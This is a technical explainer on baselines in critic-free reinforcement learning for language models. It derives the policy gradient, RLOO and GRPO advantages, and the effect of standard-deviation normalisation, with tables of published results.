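# Group-mean baselines in critic-free reinforcement learning for language models

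## Training a language model from reward, and why a baseline is subtracted

Reinforcement learning trains a system from scores on its own outputs rather than from examples of correct ones. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text, to improve how it follows instructions and solves problems in mathematics and programming. A score, or reward, of 1 carries far less information on a problem the model always solves than on one it almost never solves, so the training algorithm subtracts a reference level, called the baseline, from each reward. For a long time, the baseline came from a second neural network, the critic, which learned to predict rewards. A group-mean baseline is instead the average reward of several answers the model gives to the same question, so it needs no second network.

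Methods that work without a critic are called critic-free. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since then.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a prompt, such as a competition problem. The language model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over all the replies it could write. It generates a completion, which is the full text of its reasoning and answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A checker or a reward model then gives the completion a single numerical score, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights slightly to make high-scoring completions more likely. One step usually handles a whole batch of prompts, and a run can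 go through thousands or millions of batches, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but recipes for reasoning often omit it, as do the formulas below.

In most reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its environment responds, and the agent acts again. But when a language model answers a maths question, only the text changes from one token to the next, and the reward arrives once, at the end. Many implementations therefore treat the entire completion as a single action. Treating each token as a separate action is equally valid, and this view becomes important when training uses a critic.

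Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the completion, $\theta$ for the model's weights, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy writes $y$, and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Only the probabilities in that sum depend on the weights. Since the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, the gradient of $J$ comes out as an average over completions that the policy itself writes:

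$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. Computing it doesn't require differentiating the reward, so the reward can come from a program that compares two strings. It is an average over the policy's own samples, so a few completions give an estimate of it.

The second factor, the log-probability gradient, has one number for every weight in the model. It gives the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the log-probability of this particular completion. The reward multiplies this gradient, so a large positive reward moves the weights a long way towards making the completion more likely, a negative reward moves them the opposite way, and a reward of zero leaves them unchanged. The log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the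 formula multiplies every token's gradient by the same reward, even for tokens that had nothing to do with the answer being right.

### The proof that a baseline is free

Suppose the algorithm uses $R-b$ in place of $R$, where $b$ is any number that does not depend on the sampled completion. The extra term this brings into the expected update is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] &= b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\
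&= b\sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\
&= b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)= b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The log-probability gradient averages to zero because the probabilities of all possible completions add up to one, whatever the model's weights are. One completion's probability can rise only if the probability of others falls, so pushing equally hard on every completion has no net effect.

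The first line moves $b$ outside the sum, which is valid only because $b$ does not depend on $y$. It can still depend on the prompt, the current weights, rewards from earlier batches, or the rewards of other completions of the same prompt, provided the policy sampled those completions independently.

The result goes back to *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), which introduced a family of algorithms called REINFORCE. Williams worked with small networks of randomly firing units. He updated each weight by the product of a learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and the log-probability gradient, which he called the characteristic eligibility. He proved in his first theorem that, if all weights share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward for any baseline that is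 independent of the unit's output given its input and the weights. The analysis also applies to any learner that draws its outputs from an adjustable probability distribution, including a language model.

### Why subtract anything, then

If the average update stays the same, the benefit has to lie in the scatter around the average. The smallest case shows it. Take a policy with two possible answers, A with reward 11 and B with reward 10, and a single adjustable weight that makes A likelier as it grows (through the usual logistic curve). At the start the two are equally likely. The log-probability gradient is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the push on the weight from one sample is:

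| Baseline | Push if the policy draws A | Push if it draws B | Average push | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 | −5.0 | +0.25 | 5.25 |
| 10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

Both rows have the same average, as the proof implies. With a baseline of 0, that average is what remains after large positive and negative values nearly cancel. Averaging over $n$ samples divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so it takes 441 samples to bring the standard deviation down to the size of the average. With a baseline of 10.5, a single sample gives the exact average.

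The noise vanishes completely here only by luck. If the policy already picks A nine times in ten, the mean reward is 10.9, and subtracting it cuts the standard deviation of the push from about 3.03 to 0.24. Subtracting 10.1 would cut it to zero. The mean reward is therefore a good baseline but not, in general, the best one. Williams also knew that the baseline that minimises the variance is a different quantity and harder to estimate, and in the simulations he cites, using it gave only a slight gain in speed. Most later practitioners have settled for the mean.

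He also used a two-answer case to show that the choice of baseline can affect where a training run ends, even though the proof shows that it doesn't change the expected value of a single update. With a baseline of 0 and rewards that are always positive, each update makes whichever answer the policy sampled more likely, even if it is the worse one. Training is then a random walk that drifts towards the better answer, and some runs get stuck on the worse one. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update makes the better answer more likely.

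### The value function and the critic

The mean reward for a prompt $x$ is called the value function, $V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, $V(x)$ is the policy's success rate on that prompt, $p$. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, which is the weight a completion gets in the update. With $V(x)$ as the baseline, if the policy solves a problem 90 percent of the time, a correct completion has an advantage of 0.1 and an incorrect one −0.9. If it solves a problem 10 percent of the time, the advantages are 0.9 and −0.1, and the rare correct completion changes the model's parameters most.

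$V$ is unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in early work on training from human feedback, does this with a critic, which is usually a copy of a language model whose output layer gives a single number instead of a distribution over tokens. The critic predicts the expected reward at every token, given the prompt and everything written so far, rather than once per prompt. The proof above still applies at each token because the text before it is already fixed when the policy samples that token.

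The critic's predictions could be used to credit individual steps. If one line of reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.8, that line should get an advantage of 0.5, and the routine algebra after it should get roughly zero. PPO can compute advantages from these differences between successive predictions, from the final reward minus the prediction, or from a mixture controlled by a parameter $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the critic is a pure baseline, and its errors affect only the noise in the update. Below 1 the critic's predictions partly replace the real outcome. This usually reduces the noise further, but the critic's errors can now change the average update, because the proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the average unchanged no longer applies.

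Training a critic takes substantial memory and time. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists four models that PPO needs at once: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and the critic. The reward model is also frozen, but the critic trains alongside the policy, so it needs memory for its optimiser as well as its weights. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts this at 112 GB for a critic with 7 billion parameters, or 16 bytes per parameter. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, estimates that learning both a policy and a critic takes twice the time and memory of learning the policy alone.

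Good predictions might justify training a critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested a critic's predictions while training a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. To get a reference value for each reasoning step, they had the policy finish the solution from that point 256 times and averaged the results. The share of critic predictions within 0.05 of the reference rose slowly over training to 65 percent. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, the critic gave the best step its highest prediction about as often as chance. Yet the critic accounted for between 0.7 and 0.9 of the variation in reward, which is the usual measure of whether a critic is working. This can happen if most of that variation is between easy and hard problems, because a critic can then score well by telling those apart.

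Other measurements gave similar results. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained only its critic, and compared the critic's predictions at about 5,000 intermediate points with the average reward of the prompt's completions. On problems new to the critic, its mean error was 0.161, against 0.164 for the average. The reference values rest on only 20 continuations each, so a fair part of both errors is sampling noise. That noise does not as easily explain why the critic's predictions lay close to the group average once it had trained on the problems.

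A reason for this lies in how the critic learns. At $\lambda=1$ its training target is the same at every token, the final reward $R$. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, split the critic's average squared error over one completion into two parts:

$$\text{average squared error}=(m-R)^2+s^2,$$

where $m$ is the mean of the critic's predictions over all the tokens of the completion and $s^2$ is their variance. The term $s^2$ penalises any variation of the predictions within one completion, even where the true chance of success jumps. This cannot be the whole story, since with unlimited data the squared error still has its minimum at the true success probability for every prefix. But data are limited, and neighbouring prefixes differ by one token and push the critic's weights in nearly the same direction, so thousands of tokens amount to far fewer independent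 lessons. When the same researchers applied the critic's loss at only three well-separated positions per completion, its error fell by 36, 11 and 21 percent at points 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through.

Critics may be better than their reputation suggests. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, attribute much of the instability of critic-based training to oversized policy updates. After 800 steps, their critic separated correct from incorrect completions very well, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It already scored 0.958 at 256 tokens into a completion. Among attempts at the same problem, however, its score started near chance and reached 0.84 only at 4,096 tokens. This suggests that early in a completion, even a good critic mostly predicts how hard the problem is, which can be estimated more directly.

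### Checkable rewards and repeated sampling

The direct way is to let the policy try the problem several times and count. Two features of reasoning tasks make this practical.

A verifiable reward is one that a program can check. For a maths problem with a known answer, a short program compares the final answer with the reference and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests. No reward model has to sit in memory, and scoring eight completions takes hardly more compute than scoring one. However, somebody has to supply a reference answer for every training prompt, as Li and colleagues point out in *Unlocking the Critic*. PPO uses four models, but a verifiable reward removes the need for the reward model, and the frozen copy of the policy can go too if there is no penalty for drifting from it. That leaves the policy and the critic, so the critic is the obvious model to remove next to save memory.

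The other is that a language model can attempt the same prompt any number of times, whereas a robot cannot easily return to an earlier state. The average reward over those attempts gives an unbiased estimate of $V(x)$ without training another network, and the attempts also serve as training data. RLOO and GRPO, the best-known critic-free methods, both compute their baselines from such attempts. A model can also restart from the middle of a completion. Kazemnejad and colleagues restarted the policy from intermediate steps, nine times each by default, and beat PPO's accuracy in less total time, although each training iteration took up to twice as long with the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a smaller one.

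Averaging from the prompt alone takes less computation, but it doesn't assign credit to individual steps. It is also awkward for tasks that run over many turns in an environment that is hard to reset. How much the missing step-level credit matters seems to depend on how much data each update averages over. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally led at small batches. On short maths problems, GRPO matched the PPO variant that relied least on its critic from 256 completions per update, and overtook the variant that relied on it most from 1,024. On long tasks in a computer terminal, it caught up only at 2,048, the largest batch they tried, with a single training run per setting. In the maths runs, the critic also received the reference answer and a worked solution, which an ordinary critic lacks. Where GRPO caught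 up, they estimated that it needed less computation than PPO.

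## Taking the baseline from a group of samples in RLOO and GRPO

RLOO, the simpler of the two best-known critic-free methods, goes back to work on route planning. In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) trained a neural network to construct short tours through 20 cities, one city at a time. They sampled several tours per map and computed each tour's baseline from the others. The usual practice was to sample one tour per map and take the baseline from elsewhere, such as the average over a batch of other maps. The extra tours took little extra computation, because the network had to process the map only once, and they also served as training data. With this method, training needed less data to reach the same performance.

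*Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) credits the idea of taking the baseline from a group of samples to Mnih and Rezende, who used it in 2016 for a different objective. The 2020 paper is mostly about a more elaborate estimator that never draws the same sequence twice, and it includes the simple one as a comparison. On a small generative model with four samples at a time, the simple estimator reduced the logarithm of the gradient's variance from 13.81 without a baseline to 7.06, and the elaborate one reduced it to 7.05. The elaborate estimator performed better on the travelling salesman problem, but the two behave almost identically when duplicates are rare, and a language model that writes hundreds of tokens will seldom write the same completion twice.

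### Leaving out the completion's own reward

Suppose the policy independently writes $G$ completions $y_1,\dots,y_G$ for one prompt, and they earn rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, computes a separate baseline for each completion by averaging the rewards of the other $G-1$:

$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

The advantage of completion $i$ is its own reward minus this baseline, $R_i-b_i$. Write $s_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ for its log-probability gradient. The update weights each gradient by the advantage and averages over the group:

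$$\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-b_i)\,s_i.$$

For example, a group of eight completions might contain two correct ones (reward 1) and six incorrect ones (reward 0). For a correct completion, one of the other seven is correct, so its baseline is 1/7 (0.143) and its advantage is 0.857. For an incorrect completion, two of the other seven are correct, so its baseline is 2/7 (0.286) and its advantage is −0.286. The advantages total 1.714 for the two correct completions and −1.714 for the six incorrect ones, so they sum to zero across the group.

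With so few samples, $b_i$ is a rough estimate of the success rate $p$, and its errors add noise to the update. They do not change the average update. As proved earlier, a baseline has no effect on that average if it does not depend on the completion it applies to, and $b_i$ is computed only from other, independent samples. RLOO's average update is therefore exactly the policy gradient for any group of two or more.

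Subtracting the mean of the whole group breaks that condition, because the mean contains $R_i$ itself. The effect is easy to work out. The rewards of the group add up to $R_i+(G-1)b_i$, so the group mean is $\mu=\frac{1}{G}\big(R_i+(G-1)b_i\big)$, and

$$R_i-\mu=\frac{G\,R_i-R_i-(G-1)b_i}{G}=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i).$$

The first proposition in Bay and Yearick's *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) is that the mean-centred advantage equals the RLOO advantage times a constant that is the same for every completion in the group. With eight completions the constant is 7/8, so RLOO advantages of 0.857 and −0.286 become 0.75 and −0.25. Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 from rewards of 1 and 0 gives the same two numbers.

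So the mean-centred update is biased: on average it points in the right direction but is an eighth too short. A slightly larger learning rate corrects this. The constant would matter if a training run gave different prompts different group sizes, because a prompt with two completions would get half its RLOO weight and one with sixteen would get 15/16.

### RLOO against PPO

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) brought RLOO to training from human feedback and compared it with PPO. They argued that PPO guards against large, noisy updates that can wreck the network, a danger language models mostly don't face. In classic reinforcement learning, the network is vulnerable to such updates because it starts from random weights, but a pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. PPO limits the size of updates by clipping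 them, and in their PPO runs the clip was active less than 5 percent of the time.

They tested the methods on two datasets, one of summaries and one of dialogues in which people had marked the more helpful or harmless reply. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on both, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the dialogues. All the methods that train on reward used the same reward model within each pairing. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to test prompts with reference answers from the dataset. These are the percentages it preferred:

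| Method | Source of the baseline | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | the other 3 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | the other sample | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | moving average of past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO at λ = 1, without clipping | critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

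RLOO beat PPO in every comparison, by 32 points in the last column. That gap probably overstates the value of a group baseline. The Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers averaging only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, so something largely unrelated to baselines had gone wrong in that run. Keeping the critic but setting $\lambda$ to 1 and removing the clip recovers 20 of the 32 points.

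Comparing RLOO with the moving average is cleaner because neither method has a critic and both treat the whole completion as one action. With four samples, RLOO leads by 6 to 9 points. Some of that lead may come from averaging the gradient over several completions of the same prompt, as well as from the better baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge throughout and did not check its judgments against human ones.

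### GRPO and DeepSeek-R1

In the same month, February 2024, Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). They started from PPO, removed the critic, and put the average reward of several completions of the same question in its place. They kept most of PPO's other machinery and added one step, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

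$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2}.$$

In the group of eight, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Dividing the mean-centred values 0.75 and −0.25 by $\sigma$ gives standardised advantages of 1.732 and −0.577. Software that divides by $G-1$ inside the square root gives 1.620 and −0.540 instead. A correct completion still counts three times as much as an incorrect one, as it does under RLOO, but dividing by $\sigma$ changes how much this prompt counts relative to the others in the batch.

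*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the group size in DeepSeekMath's training as 64. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat every open model of up to 70 billion parameters in *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison on English and Chinese mathematics benchmarks.

GRPO became widely known a year later through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek first applied it directly to a pretrained model, without first training the model on worked solutions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since extended) notes that the rewards were rule-based and covered format as well as correctness. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages.

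Other kinds of training therefore contributed a good deal to the released R1. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran GRPO with the rule-based rewards and an added reward for keeping to a single language. It then generated solutions with the resulting model, kept the best, and fine-tuned on these and other material, about 800,000 samples in all. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards from learned models of human preference.

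### The update as a sum over pairs

Neither formula needs to mention a baseline at all. Subtracting the mean of the other rewards from $R_i$ is the same as averaging the differences $R_i-R_j$ over all the other completions, so the RLOO update is

$$\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}=\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(R_i-R_j)\,s_i.$$

Every pair of completions appears twice in this double sum, once as $(R_i-R_j)s_i$ and once as $(R_j-R_i)s_j$. Together these make $(R_i-R_j)(s_i-s_j)$. A group has $\binom{G}{2}=G(G-1)/2$ pairs, so counting each pair once gives

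$$\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}=\binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(R_i-R_j)(s_i-s_j).$$

The update is the average, over all pairs, of half the difference in reward times the difference in log-probability gradients. Zhou and colleagues prove this for the version without $\sigma$ and point out that it makes the update a U-statistic, a kind of average over pairs whose theory dates from 1948. All completions in a group share one $\sigma$, so GRPO's update before clipping is the same average times $(G-1)/(G\sigma)$.

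The group of eight has 28 pairs. In fifteen of them both completions are incorrect, in one both are correct, and these sixteen contribute nothing because their rewards are equal. Each of the other twelve pairs one correct completion with one incorrect one and contributes half of the correct completion's gradient minus half of the incorrect one's. Averaged over all 28, this comes to

$$\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}=\frac{12}{28}\times\frac12\,(\bar s_{+}-\bar s_{-})\approx 0.214\,(\bar s_{+}-\bar s_{-}),$$

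where $\bar s_+$ is the mean gradient of the two correct completions and $\bar s_-$ that of the six incorrect ones. Rewards of 101 and 100 in place of 1 and 0 would give the same update. A group in which every completion gets the same reward gives no update at all.

With $G=2$, training looks a lot like learning from preferences, because it compares a single pair of answers and pushes the model from the worse one towards the better one. In the tests by Ahmadian and colleagues, RLOO did nearly as well with two samples as with four, averaging 61.3 percent over the three pairings with two and 61.9 percent with four.

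### One advantage for every token

Bay and Yearick write that the advantage in GRPO "is broadcast to every token". In the group of eight, every token of a correct completion gets 1.732, including those in a false start that the model later abandoned. Every token of an incorrect completion gets −0.577, including those in nine lines of correct algebra before an error in the tenth.

A good critic could assign credit more precisely. Suppose one of the two correct completions opens with a routine set-up, then makes a substitution that raises its chance of success from 0.25 to 0.9, and finishes with more algebra. The mean-centred advantage is 0.75 for every token. A perfect critic used only as a baseline ($\lambda=1$) would also give 0.75 up to and including the substitution, but only about 0.1 to the algebra after it. Advantages computed from successive predictions ($\lambda=0$) would be 0.65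 for the substitution and roughly zero for the set-up.

The uniform version is still correct on average. Routine algebra also occurs in completions that fail, where it gets a negative weight, so over many samples its positive and negative updates largely cancel. They cancel exactly for tokens that a pair of completions shares at the start. If two completions open with the same 50 tokens, those tokens contribute the same amount to $s_i$ and $s_j$, and the difference $s_i-s_j$ removes it. Credit for that pair starts at the first token where the completions differ. After that, the formula gives the same weight to the decisive step and the filler, and the filler adds noise.

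Ahmadian and colleagues found that this did no harm. REINFORCE on whole completions matched or beat the token-by-token method with a critic and no clipping in all three pairings. But the Llama answers from those two methods averaged 47 and 39 tokens, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands. The noise from filler tokens may also explain why GRPO needed big batches to catch up with PPO in Wei and colleagues' runs, since averaging over more completions reduces that noise.

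### Clipping and the KL penalty

Sampling completions is slow, so implementations often take several optimiser steps on the same batch. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the completions. GRPO inherits PPO's correction for this. For each token it computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling,

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})},$$

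and it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in completion $i$. The clip operation replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range.

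With $\epsilon=0.2$, the objective pushes up the probability of a token in a correct completion until it reaches 1.2 times its value at sampling. Beyond that point, the token's term in the sum contributes no gradient. The objective pushes down the probability of a token in an incorrect completion until it falls to 0.8 times its value at sampling. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect and the gradient is the advantage times the log-probability gradient, apart from the division by length.

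That division gives each token in an incorrect 4,000-token completion a quarter of the weight it would get in a 1,000-token one. It also prevents the updates to a shared opening from canceling exactly when two completions differ in length.

The last term, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from drifting from the starting model. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ between the policy and a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, weighted by $\beta$. PPO for human feedback usually subtracts this penalty from the reward. GRPO keeps it outside the advantage, so $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend only on how well the completions did on the task.

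Zhou and colleagues name Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 as open reasoning models that helped validate the method. Later recipes mostly keep the advantage formula and change other parts of the training. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains on mathematics first to improve reasoning in other subjects. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) train models to use tools while solving mathematics problems.

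| Recipe | Advantage | Clip range | Averaging over tokens | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO as above | standardised | symmetric | within each completion | yes |
| *Reasoning Curriculum* | standardised | separate lower and upper limits | over all tokens in the group | none |
| *AgentMath* | standardised, with a small constant added to σ | raised upper limit | within each completion | none |
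| *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* | standardised | symmetric | within each completion | none |

*Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* both cite exploration as the reason for dropping the penalty. Raising the upper clipping limit has a similar purpose. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without being clipped. *Reasoning Curriculum* also follows a variant called DAPO in training only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect completion.

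### Training without the failures

Six of the eight completions in the example carry negative weight. A model might learn just as well without them, by imitating only its successes. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* by setting all negative advantages to zero and leaving the rest of GRPO unchanged.

They trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school mathematics problems, with eight completions per problem and at most 512 tokens per completion. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format earned 0.1. They also tried GRPO without ratios and clipping, and then the same method with raw rewards in place of advantages. A further method, RAFT, simply fine-tunes the model on the best completion in each group. The table gives average accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks:

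| Training | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| GRPO without ratios and clipping | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| Raw rewards, no baseline | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |

(The paper prints 13.4 for the untrained Llama model, but the five scores beside it average 17.2.)

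Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential. The evidence is strong for the smallest model. With positive advantages only, its reward and answer length collapsed within the first 20 steps, and it ended up worse than before training. Dropping negative advantages lowered the other two models' scores on these benchmarks by 1.6 and 0.3 points. On two Chinese mathematics benchmarks, it lowered the larger Qwen model's score by 0.4 points and raised the Llama model's by 0.2. Differences of this size could easily be noise. One extra correct answer on one of the English benchmarks adds 2.5 points to that benchmark's score and half a point to the five-benchmark average.

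The arithmetic of the policy gradient makes the mild results less surprising. Suppose rewards are 1 or 0 and the baseline is the true success rate $p$. The correct completions then contribute, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)\,R\,s\big]=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\, p,$$

and the incorrect ones supply the remaining $p\,\nabla_\theta\, p$. Both parts point in the same direction. On a problem that the policy solves a quarter of the time, dropping the failures costs a quarter of the average update. On a problem it solves nine times in ten, it costs nine tenths. What remains is also noisier, because the weights in a group no longer add up to zero.

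None of this explains a collapse, but the format reward may be partly responsible. Suppose all eight completions are wrong but one has the right format. Its reward is 0.1, the others get 0, and its standardised advantage is 2.65, more than a correct answer gets in the group with two correct. Under full GRPO, a short, well-formatted wrong answer gets a negative advantage whenever enough of the group does better. Training on positive advantages only removes that penalty. This fits the very short, degenerate outputs that Carrino and colleagues observed, though they did not test the explanation.

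Results from larger models somewhat support the milder reading. Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with RAFT on models of about 7 billion parameters. With four samples, the average win rate over the three pairings was 61.9 percent for RLOO and 59.5 percent for RAFT. With two samples, the figures were 61.3 and 56.1. RAFT trains only on the best completion, so it discards other good completions as well as the failures, and the gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of negative feedback. Still, models of this size trained with RAFT without collapsing, and their win rates were only a few points lower.

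## What dividing by the group's standard deviation changes

RLOO subtracts a mean from each reward. GRPO also divides the result by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division keeps the relative weights of responses within a group but changes how much each prompt counts. Researchers disagree about whether that is a flaw. The division has a worse effect on questions whose outcome depends on chance, where it changes what the model learns from a single prompt.

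### The update for one prompt

Suppose rewards are 1 or 0 and $k$ of the $G$ completions are correct. The group mean is $k/G$, so the mean-centred advantage is $(G-k)/G$ for a correct completion and $-k/G$ for an incorrect one. As before, $\bar s_+$ is the mean log-probability gradient of the correct completions and $\bar s_-$ that of the incorrect ones. Averaging over the group gives the update

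$$\frac1G\left[k\cdot\frac{G-k}{G}\,\bar s_+-(G-k)\cdot\frac{k}{G}\,\bar s_-\right]=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)=\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),$$

because the standard deviation of $k$ ones and $G-k$ zeros is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. GRPO divides every advantage by σ, which leaves $\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It is exact for any mixed group, whatever its size, as long as clipping and the division by length play no part.

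So both updates point in the same direction, from the incorrect completions towards the correct ones, and only the multiplier differs. For a group of eight:

| Correct completions | Mean-centred (σ²) | Standardised (σ) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.109 | 0.331 | 3.02 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.188 | 0.433 | 2.31 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.234 | 0.484 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2.00 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters mainly because it increases updates from a lopsided group by a larger factor than those from an evenly split one. It also at least doubles every update, but a higher learning rate would do the same.

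The length of the update depends on both σ and the length of $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$. Bay and Yearick treat σ alone as the length of the update, which is correct in their simplest example, a policy with a single adjustable weight per prompt, where $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ always equals 1. In a language model, $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ is a vector with billions of entries, and its length varies. With one correct completion out of eight, $\bar s_+$ is the gradient of a single text, including everything accidental about its wording. With four correct completions, some of those accidents average out.

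Suppose the gradients of the completions scatter independently and equally widely, and that this scatter is much larger than any systematic difference between correct and incorrect completions. The typical length of $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ is then 1.07 times the scatter of one completion when the group splits one to seven, and 0.71 times when it splits four to four. Multiplying by σ gives 0.35 in both cases. Under these assumptions, GRPO's updates are about equally long however the group splits, while the mean-centred updates shrink along with σ. Dividing by σ scales a group's signal and noise by the same factor, so it doesn't make that group's update more reliable.

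### What each update climbs

Averaging over many groups shows what the two methods are maximising. The expected value of $R\,s$ is $\nabla_\theta p$, where $p$ is the success rate on the prompt. Among correct completions alone, the average log-probability gradient is therefore $\nabla_\theta p/p$, and among incorrect ones it is $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$. Subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{correct}]-\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{incorrect}]=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p(1-p)}.$$

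In a large group σ² is close to $p(1-p)$. Multiplying by σ² gives $\nabla_\theta p$, so mean-centred training climbs the success rate itself. Multiplying by σ gives

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big),$$

so GRPO climbs a stretched version of the success rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this is one case of a general pattern. A method that weights completions by their own 0/1 reward and the number of other successes in the group climbs, on average, some function $h(p)$ of the success rate. The slope $h'(p)$ is the weight the method puts on a small improvement at that level of success.

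Rejection sampling, the simplest method to compare, samples completions, throws away the incorrect ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Its average update is the average gradient of the correct completions, $\nabla_\theta p/p$, which is the gradient of $\log p$. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would give an objective close to the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

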